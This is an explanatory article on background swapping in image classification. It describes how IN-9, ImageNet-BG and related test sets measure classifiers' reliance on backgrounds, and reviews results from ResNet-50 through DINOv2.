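# Background-swapped training images and how far image classifiers rely on backgrounds

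## Why classifiers learn backgrounds, and what swapping them changes

An image classifier is a program that takes in a photograph and returns a label, such as "dog" or "truck". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which learn from photographs that people have labelled. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. To swap a background, researchers cut the labelled object out of one photograph, place it on a background from another photograph or a generative model, and keep the label. They use the swapped images to measure how much a classifier depends on the background, and to train classifiers that depend on it less.

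### How a classifier comes to use the background

The network gives every possible label a score, and a formula called the loss measures the mismatch between those scores and the correct label as a single number. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers in small steps to lower the average loss over the whole training set. Papers call this empirical risk minimisation (ERM), and a plainer name is standard training.

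The average loss doesn't identify which pixels belong to the object, so a pattern in the grass that lowers the loss counts as much as a pattern in the animal. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) illustrate the consequence with a thought experiment in *Invariant Risk Minimization*. Suppose most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert. A network can then get a low training error by labelling green landscapes "cow" and beige ones "camel", but it will fail on a clear picture of a cow on a beach.

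Classifiers can also fail to recognize cows in real photographs taken on beaches. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, ran three photographs through a commercial image-tagging service. For cows in an alpine pasture, it returned "cow" with 0.99 confidence. For a cow at the seaside, its top five labels were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore". For a third picture, also by the water, it returned "mammal" but not "cow".

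The foreground is the set of pixels showing the object that the label names, and the background is every other pixel. A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and the label that holds in the training data but need not hold elsewhere. Arjovsky and colleagues describe it as a correlation that we do not expect to hold in the future as it did in the past. Grass and the label "cow" have a spurious correlation, and *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026) reports another between graffiti and the label "freight car" in ImageNet, the large collection of labelled photographs used in much of this research.

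Average accuracy hides the problem because photographs that break the pattern are rare. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) therefore divide the data into groups, one for each combination of label and background type, so cows and camels on grass and sand make four groups. Worst-group accuracy is the classifier's accuracy on the group where it does worst, and it can be much lower than average accuracy. On Waterbirds, a set of images of birds pasted onto water or land scenes, a network with standard training classified 97.3% of test images correctly on average and 60.0% in its worst group.

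*Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) reviews two existing explanations for why a classifier uses the grass in a picture of a cow. One explanation is that the object alone does not settle every case, since the animal may be small or half hidden, so the background adds information that a classifier has to use to maximise accuracy. The other is simplicity bias, which means that when both features predict the label, training by small steps favours whichever is easier to learn, and a patch of green is easier to learn than the outline of a cow.

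Neither covers the case where the object's shape fully determines the label and is easy to learn. Nagarajan and colleagues tested this case with handwritten digits sorted into two classes, adding one number to represent a background colour. They strengthened the link between colour and class in training, then completely reversed it at test time. Test accuracy fell as the training link got stronger, even though the digits alone were enough to separate the classes. They attribute this to two imbalances. The first is geometric. A rule that uses colour for the many typical examples, and shape only for the few exceptions, can fit the data with smaller weights than a rule that uses shape for everything. The second is statistical. Typical examples far outnumber the exceptions, so early training steps make the classifier rely heavily on colour, and later steps reduce that reliance only slowly. In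 their easy tasks, a classifier trained on data with neither imbalance did not rely on the colour.

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves the simplicity account for a small nonlinear network. Each input is a list of d entries, each +1 or −1. The true label is −x₁x₂, which is +1 exactly when the first two entries differ, so the network has to combine two entries to get it. The third entry, x₃, stands in for the background and equals the label in a fraction 1 − λ of the examples, where λ is small. The network learns x₃ first, and exponentially fast, which then hinders it from learning the true rule. By the end of training, it is right on almost every example where x₃ equals the label and wrong on almost every example where it doesn't. About the same number of training examples would have been enough to learn the true rule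 if x₃ had been uninformative.

The theorem assumes that the share of exceptions shrinks towards zero as d grows, which is a strong condition. For a fixed share, LaBonte and Muthukumar have only preliminary evidence, but it is more encouraging. The network seems to learn the true rule eventually, though it also keeps the shortcut.

Larger networks have the same two problems. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) compares networks trained on skewed data with networks trained on clean data, and splits the loss of accuracy into a part due to encoding the spurious feature and a part due to forgetting the real one. Layers near the input contribute mostly to the encoding, and deeper layers mostly to the forgetting. A fix therefore has to stop the network from using the grass and also make it learn the cow properly.

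Newer models still have this problem. Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, tested CLIP and SigLIP 2, two widely used networks that learn from images paired with text, on Waterbirds without further training. CLIP's accuracy was 74.5% on average and 51.3% in its worst group, while SigLIP 2's was 72.4% and 50.9%. Both worst-group figures are close to the 50% expected from guessing between the two labels.

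### The swap

A swap needs to know where the object is. That is the job of the mask, a map the size of the image that holds a 1 at every foreground pixel and a 0 at every background pixel. The new image is then

new image = mask × foreground image + (1 − mask) × background image

The foreground image supplies the object, and the background image supplies the surroundings. The multiplication is done separately for each pixel and colour channel. For example, a pixel might have a brightness of 200 in the cow photograph and 40 in the beach photograph. If the pixel lies on the cow, the mask is 1 and the result is 1 × 200 + 0 × 40 = 200. If it lies outside the cow, the mask is 0 and the result is 40. The combined image keeps the foreground image's label.

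The background image usually contains an object of its own, which must be removed first. Infilling means filling the hole this leaves, either by copying nearby pixels or by using a trained model to generate plausible content. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, copied strips of the remaining background. They avoided trained models because such a model might learn to fill a gap in a flower with an insect, which would put the class they had just removed back into the background.

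An invented example shows how swapping changes the statistics. It has 100 images of cows and 100 of camels, and in one out of ten images in every group, the animal is too blurred to identify by its shape. Random swapping gives each animal a background drawn from the whole pool, regardless of the animal's label.

| Invented counts | Original photographs | After random swapping |
|---|---|---|
| Cows on grass | 90 | 50 |
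| Cows on sand | 10 | 50 |
| Camels on grass | 10 | 50 |
| Camels on sand | 90 | 50 |
| Correct by background alone | 180 of 200 | 100 of 200 |
| Correct by shape, guessing when blurred | 190 of 200 | 190 of 200 |
| Correct by shape, using background when blurred | 198 of 200 | 190 of 200 |

Before the swap, the rule "grass means cow" is right nine times out of ten, but its worst-group accuracy is zero because it gets every cow on sand wrong. After the swap, it does no better than chance. The shape rule scores the same in both columns because the swap changes only the backgrounds.

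The pool does not need to be split evenly between grass and sand, as long as each new background is chosen independently of the animal. If 70% of the pool were grass, about 70% of the cows and 70% of the camels would be placed on grass, so the background would still not help the classifier distinguish them. If each cow's new background came only from other cow photographs, the counts would stay at roughly 90 and 10, and the correlation would remain.

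The last row shows that on the original photographs, the best of the three rules uses the background and classifies eight more images correctly than the rule that uses shape alone. Learning to use the grass therefore serves the objective of standard training, and a classifier that stops using it can lose some accuracy on ordinary pictures, where cows and grass tend to appear together.

Background swapping assumes that the label depends on the foreground alone. Roder and Schweighofer (2026) formalize this in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, where the foreground causally determines the label and the background causally determines a separate attribute, such as "water" or "land". The assumption seems right for cows, since a cow on the moon would still be a cow. It is less convincing for a class like "jetty", which is hard to define without the water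 around it. Xiao and colleagues add that people also use context, and may need it when the object is blurry or distorted. The assumption also depends on the mask capturing the whole object. If the mask cuts off a camel's hump, the image keeps the label "camel" but loses part of the evidence for it.

### As a test and as training data

Swapped images serve two purposes, and a good deal of confusion comes from running them together.

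Researchers can use background swapping as a test by training a classifier on ordinary photographs, freezing it, and measuring how its accuracy changes when the backgrounds do. *LeVLJEPA* (2026) trains a simple classifier on original images and then tests it, without retraining, on the mixed-background versions of ImageNet-9, a nine-class subset of ImageNet. A drop in accuracy measures that classifier's sensitivity to the swap. Some of the drop may come from the rough edges and traces of the old scene that cutting and pasting leave, so a sound test has to control for them.

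Training on background-swapped images changes the classifier itself. In Roder and Schweighofer's method, each training step draws a foreground at random, draws a background separately, pastes the two together and makes a standard training update on the result. Because the backgrounds no longer predict the label, relying on them no longer lowers the average loss. Zaazou and Thomas make a related argument that averaging the network's internal description of one object over many randomly chosen scenes makes the scenes' contribution settle towards a constant that is the same for every class.

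A classifier trained on pasted images will tend to do well on a test made of pasted images, because its training images had the same kind of cut edges. So a gain on such a test doesn't by itself show whether the classifier will do better on a photo of a real cow on a real beach.

### Work before 2020

Both uses predate current networks. In *Local Features and Kernels for Classification of Texture and Object Categories*, Zhang, Marszałek and colleagues (2007) used classifiers that describe an image as an unordered collection of small local features, such as corners and blobs. They used hand-drawn object regions from the PASCAL benchmark (bicycles, cars, motorbikes and people) to separate the features on the object from those around it. They then replaced the surrounding features, rather than pixels, with features from other random images or from a fixed camera pointed at one natural scene.

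Background features alone were often enough to identify the class on the easier of two test sets. On the harder one they performed much worse, and close to chance for bicycles. A classifier trained on the original images did much worse when the test backgrounds were shuffled. A classifier trained on shuffled backgrounds did about as well on the original images as one trained on the originals, but training on isolated objects, or on objects with the near-constant scene, worked less well. Zhang and colleagues concluded that varied backgrounds in training make a classifier more robust. They also found that the object features contributed most to classification, and that adding the background features did not improve it.

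A decade later, Zhu, Xie and Yuille (2016) returned to the question with neural networks in *Object Recognition with and without Objects*. They blacked out the rectangle around each labelled object in ImageNet photographs and trained AlexNet, an early and influential network, on what was left. It chose the right label out of 1,000 for 14.4% of the test images, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. They then merged the labels into 127 broader ones so that people could do the task too. On backgrounds alone, the network scored 41.7% and the human volunteers 18.4%. On images cropped to the object, the network scored 75.3% and the volunteers 81.3%.

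The 14.4% measures how much information a network can get from backgrounds when it trains on nothing else, not how much of a normal classifier's accuracy comes from them. When Zhu and colleagues tested an AlexNet trained on ordinary photographs on the blacked-out images, it scored only 3.8%. That figure doesn't settle how much a normal classifier relies on backgrounds either, because large black rectangles are unusual in ordinary photographs. Xiao and colleagues object to the rectangles for much the same reason. A rectangle also reveals the object's size and proportions.

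Beery and colleagues used unedited pictures from camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by passing animals, so each location has nearly the same background in every picture. A network trained at some locations misclassified 19.1% of new images from those locations and 41.0% of images from other locations. Cropping the pictures to the animals, which removes most of the background, cut both errors by more than half, to 8.1% and 19.6%. The error at new locations was still more than double the error at familiar ones, so something besides the wider scene must differ between locations. Lighting and the camera itself are obvious candidates, and the cropped pictures still contain a little of the scene.

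Moving an object while leaving everything else in place rules out most of those rival explanations. According to Xiao and colleagues' survey of earlier work, Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos did this in 2018 with object detectors, which locate objects as well as name them. They pasted an object from one photograph into another and found that a detector's response to it could depend on its position in the picture. The added object could also cause mistakes about objects already in the scene.

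## How the mixed-background versions of ImageNet are built and read

ImageNet-9 (IN-9), released by Xiao and colleagues in 2020, is a standard test set for measuring how much classifiers rely on backgrounds. It shows the same objects on their own backgrounds, on other backgrounds and on none. Researchers can therefore attribute a change in accuracy to the background, as long as they compare the right two versions.

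### From ImageNet to nine classes

ImageNet has 1,000 labels, many as narrow as a single dog breed. Xiao and colleagues needed bounding boxes, the rectangles annotators had drawn around labelled objects, but too few images had them for 1,000 separate classes. They therefore merged labels that share an ancestor in WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. The nine resulting classes are dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. The "dog" class covers 116 ImageNet labels, while "fish" covers 16.

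Xiao and colleagues used only images with exactly one box, and more than half of that box had to remain after the image was cropped for input to a network. They then used an algorithm called GrabCut to turn the box into an outline of the object. GrabCut treats everything outside the box as background, estimates which colours are typical of the object and of its surroundings, and redraws the boundary until it stops changing. They dropped the images on which GrabCut failed.

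Each background was made by removing the object's whole bounding box rather than just its outlined shape. The largest horizontal or vertical strip outside the box was then repeated to cover the full image, and the hole was filled from this tiled picture. Images in which the box took up more than 90% of the area were left out because almost no background remained.

Tiling is crude, but it avoids the risk that a trained infilling model will paint the removed object back in, such as an insect on a flower. That error would be worse than an ugly patch, because a classifier that correctly recognised the repainted insect would appear to rely on the background. Xiao and colleagues also noted that more advanced methods could be slow, and inaccurate when the hole was large, as it is in many ImageNet images.

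They then discarded images at random until each class had 5,045 training images and 450 test images, for totals of 45,405 and 4,050.

Xiao and colleagues cleaned only the test set by hand. They removed cutouts that kept a lot of the old background or missed the object altogether, and background images that still showed the class, for instance because a photograph contained two dogs and only one had a bounding box. The training set still contains such mistakes, so some of its pasted images are labelled "dog" but contain no dog. Hand-cleaning limits these errors at test time, but it also means that test scores apply to objects a simple algorithm can cut out well.

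### The eight versions and IN-9L

| Version | Object | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Only-BG-B | Box filled with black | Its own |
| Only-BG-T | Box filled with tiles | Its own |
| No-FG | Outline filled with black | Its own |
| Only-FG | Kept | Black |
| Mixed-Same | Kept | From a random image of the same class |
| Mixed-Rand | Kept | From a random image of a random class |
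| Mixed-Next | Kept | From a random image of the next class |

The three mixed versions take their backgrounds from Only-BG-T, where the original object has been removed. In Mixed-Next, the classes are numbered 1 to 9, and each takes its backgrounds from the next class, with class 9 taking them from class 1. If dogs are class 1 and birds are class 2, every dog appears on a background from a bird image. Backgrounds in Mixed-Next are therefore consistently misleading, while those in Mixed-Rand are uninformative.

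No-FG is harder to interpret than the other background-only versions. *OAMixer* (2022) calls it controversial whether a model should recognise these images, since the object's silhouette is still there. The silhouette seems to help. A network that Xiao and colleagues trained on ordinary photographs scored 55.8% on No-FG and 34.0% on Only-BG-B, where only a rectangle marks the object's place.

That network was trained on IN-9L, which contains all the ImageNet photographs in the nine classes, with or without a bounding box. IN-9L is about four times the size of IN-9 and contains only unedited images. Researchers use it to train stronger classifiers, which they then test on the versions in the table.

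### Whether the random class can be the object's own

"A random class" could mean any of the nine classes or any of the eight other than the image's own. It probably means any of the nine, since Xiao and colleagues state no exclusion in their paper, and in their own summary they describe the background as coming from "a different random image".

Xiao and colleagues' claim that these backgrounds give no information about the label also requires that a background can come from the object's own class. If that class were excluded, a fish background would rule out "fish", and guessing among the remaining eight classes would succeed 12.5% of the time instead of 11.1%.

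About one Mixed-Rand image in nine should therefore have a background from the right class, which slightly dilutes the test. Let s be the accuracy with same-class backgrounds and w the average accuracy with backgrounds from the other eight classes. Then

Mixed-Rand accuracy = s/9 + 8w/9

Mixed-Same accuracy − Mixed-Rand accuracy = s − (s/9 + 8w/9) = 8/9 × (s − w)

So a measured difference of 8 points means that a wrong-class background costs 9.

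The broad classes further weaken the contrast between Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand. *An Empirical Study into Clustering of Unseen Datasets with Self-Supervised Encoders* (2024) describes Mixed-Same backgrounds as appropriate for the object and Mixed-Rand backgrounds as possibly out of context. But it points out that toucans and flamingos are both labelled "bird", so Mixed-Same can put a flamingo in a toucan's forest. Mixed-Rand can also put a toucan in a monkey's forest, which is a plausible setting for it.

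### The BG-Gap and why it starts from Mixed-Same

Xiao and colleagues define the BG-Gap as accuracy on Mixed-Same minus accuracy on Mixed-Rand. Images in both sets have the same cut edges and traces of the old scene, so most of the accuracy lost to pasting cancels in the subtraction. The drop from the original photographs to Mixed-Rand would include that loss.

A ResNet-50, a widely used network, trained on ImageNet lost 19.9 points of accuracy from Original to Mixed-Rand, but its BG-Gap was only 6.0 points. Using the original photographs as the baseline would therefore have attributed a drop in accuracy more than three times as large to backgrounds.

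The control isn't exact, because the same cutout may look rougher in Mixed-Rand. A fringe of sky left around a bird probably stands out less against the sky from another bird image than against the grass from a dog image.

The tiled backgrounds also retain some information about the removed object. Objects of different classes tend to fill different amounts of the picture, and a network may be able to infer the size of the removed box from the tiles. To measure this effect, Xiao and colleagues trained a network on Only-FG, which contains objects on black backgrounds, and tested it on background-only images. It scored about 23%, compared with 11% for chance. A network trained on Mixed-Rand scored about 15%, perhaps because an object's size is harder to judge against a real background.

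Xiao and colleagues attribute the 23% to box size. Some of it could instead come from scraps of scenery left on the training cutouts, which nobody cleaned by hand and which could have taught the network a little about backgrounds. Either way, the information in box size does not cancel completely in the BG-Gap, because the tiled area in a Mixed-Same image has the size of an object from the correct class, while in Mixed-Rand it usually has the size of an object from another class. A small part of the gap may therefore reflect the size of the removed object rather than the scene around it.

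### Why both accuracies have to be read

As these invented classifiers show, the gap can shrink because the lower accuracy rises or because the higher one falls, so readers need both accuracies to interpret it.

| Invented classifier | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | BG-Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 90% | 75% | 15 points |
| Improved on random backgrounds | 90% | 85% | 5 points |
| Worse on both | 70% | 65% | 5 points |
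| Guessing at random | 11% | 11% | 0 points |

The second and third classifiers have the same gap, but only the second is an improvement. Ranking the four classifiers by gap alone would put the one that has learned nothing first.

This happens with real networks too. In Xiao and colleagues' results, training on Only-FG instead of Original cut the gap from 20.2 to 11.8 points, but accuracy fell from 73.8% to 47.6% on Mixed-Same and from 53.6% to 35.9% on Mixed-Rand. A network trained on Mixed-Next had a gap of −4.8 points even though it relied heavily on backgrounds. It had learned that each background indicates the class before it in the list, so it scored 78.1% on Mixed-Next but only 48.5% on Mixed-Same, where that rule gives the wrong answer.

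The gap is also an average over images. If a swap turns 5 correct answers in 100 into errors and corrects none, the gap is 5 points. It is also 5 points if the swap turns 20 correct answers into errors and corrects 15 others, although that classifier is far more sensitive to backgrounds.

Comparing predictions image by image separates these cases. Xiao and colleagues did this with Original, Mixed-Rand and Only-BG-T, and counted an image as needing its background if the network classified the original correctly but the Mixed-Rand version incorrectly. Because this rule doesn't use Mixed-Same, it also counts images that the network got wrong because of a ragged edge.

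*DECAF* (Lei You, 2026) pairs the versions more carefully in an audit of 72 models. A pair counts as showing background reliance if the model is right on the same-class background, and the random-class background either changes its answer or lowers its probability for the true class by at least 0.20. The probability threshold detects losses of confidence that accuracy misses. The audit has a separate category for cases where the model switches to the class the new background came from. Such a switch is better evidence that the background misled the model than an arbitrary mistake would be.

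The audit also covers pairs in which the swap changed the model's score by less than 0.02. Some of those predictions still changed substantially when Lei You corrupted the background in other ways. A small change under one swap therefore doesn't show that the model ignores the background of that image.

### ImageNet-BG and the recombined ImageNet

Two newer sets keep ImageNet's narrow labels and use better masks. *ImageNet-BG* (Piekarek and Szyc, 2025) takes objects from ImageNet-S, a part of ImageNet with pixel-level masks, and places them on scene photographs from the SUN397 collection, on textures, on plain white or black, and on random noise. The set has 434,121 images, including the unaltered ones, and is meant primarily for testing.

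The backgrounds come from outside ImageNet, so they don't have a tiled hole where an ImageNet object used to be, which should remove the size leak. The range of backgrounds also lets a researcher check whether a classifier is confused by a competing scene or by the loss of the familiar one. Piekarek and Szyc chose their real backgrounds in three ways and found no significant differences in the results.

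They also had people rate how well each class survives being cut out of its background, considering its detail, cropping, size and distinctiveness. For IN-9, each test image was only kept or removed. For ConvNeXt-L, the most robust network they tested, real backgrounds lowered accuracy by 9.5 points over all classes and by 4.9 points over the classes with the top rating. Accuracy on "maypole", which was rated one star out of four, fell from 98.4% to 10.2% on average across the models. A maypole cut out of its surroundings may be little more than a pole, so this drop is probably due more to the cutout than to reliance on backgrounds.

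ImageNet-BG has no counterpart to Mixed-Same. Piekarek and Szyc measure every drop in accuracy from the unaltered photographs, so their figures include the loss caused by pasting itself and are not comparable with a BG-Gap.

*ForAug* (Nauen, Moser and colleagues, 2025) does have that control. It is mainly a training method, but it also recombines ImageNet's 50,000 validation images into a test with 49,751 pairs of objects and backgrounds. The test compares backgrounds from the same class with backgrounds from all classes, and the objects are pasted onto new backgrounds in both conditions. With 1,000 classes, "same class" now means the same species or type of object, and a background drawn from all classes comes from the object's own class only about one time in a thousand.

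Nauen and colleagues fill the holes with trained models, which Xiao and colleagues had avoided. As a safeguard, they make up to three candidate masks per image and run six classifiers on the resulting cutouts and backgrounds. They keep the pair whose cutout best supports the label and whose background supports it least, with a penalty for very large cutouts. They also discard backgrounds that are at least 80% infilled. If the infilling model painted an insect back onto a flower, that candidate would score worse, but it could still be chosen if the alternatives were worse.

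The test can also vary the object's position and size, which IN-9 does not control. A ResNet-50's accuracy was on average 24% lower, in relative terms, when the object was in one of the eight outer cells of a three-by-three grid than when it was in the centre.

However, some of the difference between the two background conditions could come from object size. ForAug sets the size of a pasted object partly by how much of the picture the background's original object filled, so a same-class background will tend to give a bird a typical size for that bird, while a background from a truck photograph may enlarge it. Nauen and colleagues also report a gap on IN-9 itself, but they calculate it from original and random backgrounds, so it differs from the BG-Gap that Xiao and colleagues defined.

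## How much accuracy comes from backgrounds

The question of how much accuracy comes from backgrounds can mean three things: how well a network can classify images from the background alone, how much a classifier with standard training uses the background when the object is also visible, or how many correct answers that classifier would lose without the background. The answers can differ widely. For example, grass may be an excellent clue that an image contains a cow, but a classifier may not use it at all, or may use it in every image and need it for the correct answer in only a few.

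Xiao and colleagues measured all three on ImageNet-9. The figures here come from the June 2020 version of their paper, in which a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet has a BG-Gap (accuracy on Mixed-Same minus accuracy on Mixed-Rand) of 6.0 points. A BG-Gap of 7.3 points has also appeared for ResNet-50, so anyone comparing newer models with the 2020 result should check which figure they are using.

### What a background predicts by itself

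To see how much information backgrounds hold, Xiao and colleagues trained networks on images with the object removed. A ResNet-50 trained on tiled backgrounds (Only-BG-T) correctly labelled 50.3% of new images of the same kind and 49.1% of ordinary photographs. Training on images with a black box in the object's place gave 54.3% and 42.1% on the same two tests. Guessing would give 11.1%. Xiao and colleagues summarise these results as 40–50% accuracy, which is fair if one excludes the network trained on No-FG images. That network correctly labelled 70.9% of No-FG images, but those images keep the object's silhouette.

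Some of the 50% accuracy comes from the object's approximate size, which the tiles reveal. Having only nine classes also makes the task easier, because water strongly suggests "fish" but is much weaker evidence for a particular kind of fish. When Zhu and colleagues trained AlexNet on backgrounds with 1,000 labels and black rectangles covering the objects, it reached only 14.4%.

### How much a normal classifier uses the background

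Xiao and colleagues found BG-Gaps of 13 to 22 points for networks trained on IN-9L, the larger set of unedited photographs, and 6 to 14 points for networks trained on all of ImageNet. They trained or tested the ResNet-50 in every setting, so its results are the easiest to follow across them.

| ResNet-50 trained on | Original | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | BG-Gap | Only-BG-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
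| IN-9 | 86.0% | 73.8% | 53.6% | 20.2 points | 40.5% |
| IN-9L | 96.3% | 89.9% | 75.6% | 14.3 points | 43.6% |
| ImageNet | 96.2% | 82.3% | 76.3% | 6.0 points | 17.8% |

Xiao and colleagues took the small gap in the last row as a sign that ImageNet models depend less on backgrounds. One possible reason is that a network has to rely on the dog itself to tell 116 kinds of dog apart. To test whether finer labels reduce reliance on backgrounds, they took 144 ImageNet labels, sixteen for each broad class, and merged them step by step into nine, keeping the same photographs. Training on all 144 labels gave a gap of 13.3 points, only 2.3 points smaller than the gap from training on nine, and it lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs.

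Xiao and colleagues tested whether the larger amount of data was responsible by varying the training set from a quarter of the size of IN-9 to four times its size. Accuracy rose with more data on every version, but the gap hardly changed. In the table, however, moving from IN-9 to the four times larger IN-9L cut the gap by 5.9 points. The two experiments used different photographs and training settings, so they don't strictly contradict each other, but the case against data size looks weaker than the dedicated test suggests. Xiao and colleagues left the question open, suggesting that photographs from ImageNet's other classes might help, or that the nine classes would need more photographs than ImageNet has.

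The ImageNet network's gap is smaller mainly because it does worse on same-class backgrounds, at 82.3% against 89.9% for the IN-9L network. On random backgrounds it is barely better, at 76.3% against 75.6%. In a wider version of the same network, the copy trained on ImageNet also has the smaller gap, but it is less accurate on both same-class and random backgrounds. ImageNet training therefore seems to make a network benefit less from a matching background, without making it much better at handling a mismatched one.

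The list of labels may be part of the reason. Only 370 of ImageNet's 1,000 labels belong to the nine classes, so an ImageNet network can label a picture of a bird pasted onto a beach "seashore", which a nine-class network cannot do. If such labels count as errors, they would lower the ImageNet network's score on both mixed versions and on bare backgrounds, which matches the table. Xiao and colleagues did not test this explanation.

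Models with higher accuracy on ImageNet generally also had higher accuracy on every version of IN-9, including the background-only ones. Among five ImageNet models, the weakest scored 15.7% on Only-BG-T and the strongest 20.6%, though accuracy dipped to 11.9% in between. On Mixed-Rand, accuracy rose from 56.1% for the weakest model to 77.6% for the strongest. Better models were therefore learning more about both backgrounds and objects, with faster gains on objects.

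Xiao and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the background-only trend. Classifiers may need backgrounds to reach their reported accuracy, or something in how people design and train them may favour background features. In the second case, removing the reliance on backgrounds would require a deliberate change to training.

### How often a model needs the background

A classifier may use the background and still get the right answer without it. To count the images for which the network needs the background, Xiao and colleagues sorted the test images into five categories based on the network's answers on three versions of each image.

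| Category | Original photograph | Random background | Background alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background required | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Background and foreground required | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Background fools | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| Background and foreground fool | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Background irrelevant | Right or wrong | Same as on the original | Either |

The random-background image stands in for the object alone, and Only-BG-T for the background alone. If the network recognises a bird only in its own marsh, the image goes into the top row when the marsh alone is also classified as "bird", and into the row below when the correct answer requires both bird and marsh. These two categories made up about 35% of the test images for the network trained on IN-9. That network classified 86.0% of the ordinary photographs correctly, so the two categories account for about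 four in ten of its correct answers. Cases where the background led to a wrong answer were rare, at 3%.

The 35% is easy to over-read. Simple bookkeeping ties it to the accuracies in the table of ResNet-50 results:

Original accuracy − Mixed-Rand accuracy = share that required the background − share that the background fooled

For this network, the left side is 86.0 − 53.6 = 32.4 points, which agrees with roughly 35% minus 3%. The 35% therefore nearly equals the whole drop in accuracy from ordinary photographs to random backgrounds, including any damage from cutting and pasting. Of those 32.4 points, the network loses 12.2 on Mixed-Same, where the new background still comes from the right class. Some of the 12.2 may come from replacing a bird's own marsh with another bird's forest, but ragged edges probably account for a good part of it.

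The one-third figure is also for the weakest network in the table. The same calculation gives drops of 20.7 points (IN-9L) and 19.9 points (ImageNet) for the stronger networks, and the share of images that require the background must be at least as large as the drop. For a good 2020 classifier, "at least a fifth, by a generous definition of need" would therefore be a better description than "a third".

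### The worst background, and a merely hard one

The paper's most quoted number is 87.5%, the share of foregrounds for which Xiao and colleagues could find a background that made a network trained on IN-9L predict the background's class instead of the object's.

This is a worst case, because a foreground counts if even one background fools the network. Suppose, for illustration, that each background has a 0.5% chance of fooling the network about a given dog, and a researcher tries 400 of them. If the trials are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.995⁴⁰⁰, or about 87%, even though a background picked at random would fool the network only once in 200 tries. The real network trained on IN-9L misclassified 24.4% of Mixed-Rand images, counting errors from every cause.

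The effects of real backgrounds aren't independent, and a few backgrounds are far more misleading than the rest. The strongest insect background made the network classify 52% of non-insect foregrounds as insects. Trying every insect background raised this to 66.6%. The 87.5% figure is relevant to someone who expects an adversary to choose the background, but not to someone who wants to know how well a classifier recognizes a cow on a beach.

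Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, tested a case between the average and the worst by fixing one background type for each type of object, such as sea for every truck. Li searched all 40,320 ways to pair eight object labels with eight background labels for the one on which 20 ImageNet classifiers did worst, then tried that pairing on other classifiers and new photographs. Fourteen of the other classifiers passed a check for pasting damage, meaning that their accuracy hardly changed when objects were pasted back onto their original photographs. These fourteen had a mean accuracy of 50.3% over random pairings and 43.7% on the hard one.

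That 6.6-point drop is small compared with 87.5%, and it came mostly from airplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea. When Li removed those two objects and those two backgrounds, the hardest remaining pairing lowered accuracy by about 3 points. Among the classifiers used to make the selection, the effect depended heavily on the object. Compared with the same cutouts on plain grey, no background changed accuracy on dogs by more than about 2 points, while accuracy on airplanes fell 4 points in front of clouds and 51 in front of buildings. Rarity does not seem to explain the drop for buildings, since 37% of the photographs with airplanes in the collection Li used also show a building. Accuracy fell less for classifiers trained on more data than the standard ImageNet set, by 4.6 points compared with 7.2 for the others, though only five classifiers had the extra data.

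### Adding noise instead of swapping

These tests all use pasted images, but *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* (Moayeri, Pope and colleagues, 2022) leaves each object in its own scene and adds random noise to either the object's pixels or the background's. The study uses RIVAL10, a dataset built for this purpose, with about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten classes and an outline of every object. If noise on the background lowers a classifier's accuracy more than noise on the object, the classifier relies more on the background.

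Raw differences would be unfair to models that resist noise in general, because they have less accuracy to lose. Moayeri and colleagues therefore divide the difference by the largest value it could take:

relative foreground sensitivity = (b − f) / (2 × min(a, 1 − a))

Here b is the accuracy with a noisy background, f is the accuracy with a noisy foreground, and a is the average of the two. The result runs from −1 to 1, and higher values mean the object matters more. A model with b = 90% and f = 70% averages 80%, so it scores 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5. A model with b = 60% and f = 40% has the same 20-point difference but scores 0.2 / 1.0 = 0.2, because the largest possible difference at an average of 50% is 100 points.

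On average, the models were more sensitive to noise on the object than to noise on the background. The exceptions were ships and birds, for which foreground sensitivity was low across models and background noise often did more harm. The training method also mattered. Adversarial training, which uses images altered slightly to cause errors and is meant to make a network robust, made ResNets rely relatively more on backgrounds. Xiao and colleagues had likewise found that it did not reduce the BG-Gap. Contrastive training, in which a network learns to match related images or to match images with their captions (as in CLIP), also lowered relative foreground sensitivity.

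The noise test is also limited, because it only measures what happens when the background becomes hard to read. A swap provides a clear background that suggests the wrong answer, and a classifier could cope with one kind of change but not the other.

### Newer models

By 2025, accuracy on the mixed versions of IN-9 had risen a lot, but the gap had not shrunk much. In *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations*, Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2025) tested several newer models, including two sizes of DINOv2, a network trained on unlabeled images.

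| Model | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | BG-Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (Xiao and colleagues, 2020) | 82.3% | 76.3% | 6.0 points |
| ResNet-152, modern training | 92.1% | 87.4% | 4.7 points |
| DINOv2, medium | 93.1% | 87.1% | 6.0 points |
| DINOv2, large | 95.5% | 90.2% | 5.3 points |

The gap has closed slowly, if at all, although the trend across models in 2020 suggested that it would close. It equaled a quarter of the ResNet-50's errors on Mixed-Rand and equals more than half of the large DINOv2's, because the improvement has come mostly from removing other errors. Aniraj and colleagues point out that DINOv2's much larger training collection did not give it a smaller gap than ordinary networks trained well on ImageNet alone.

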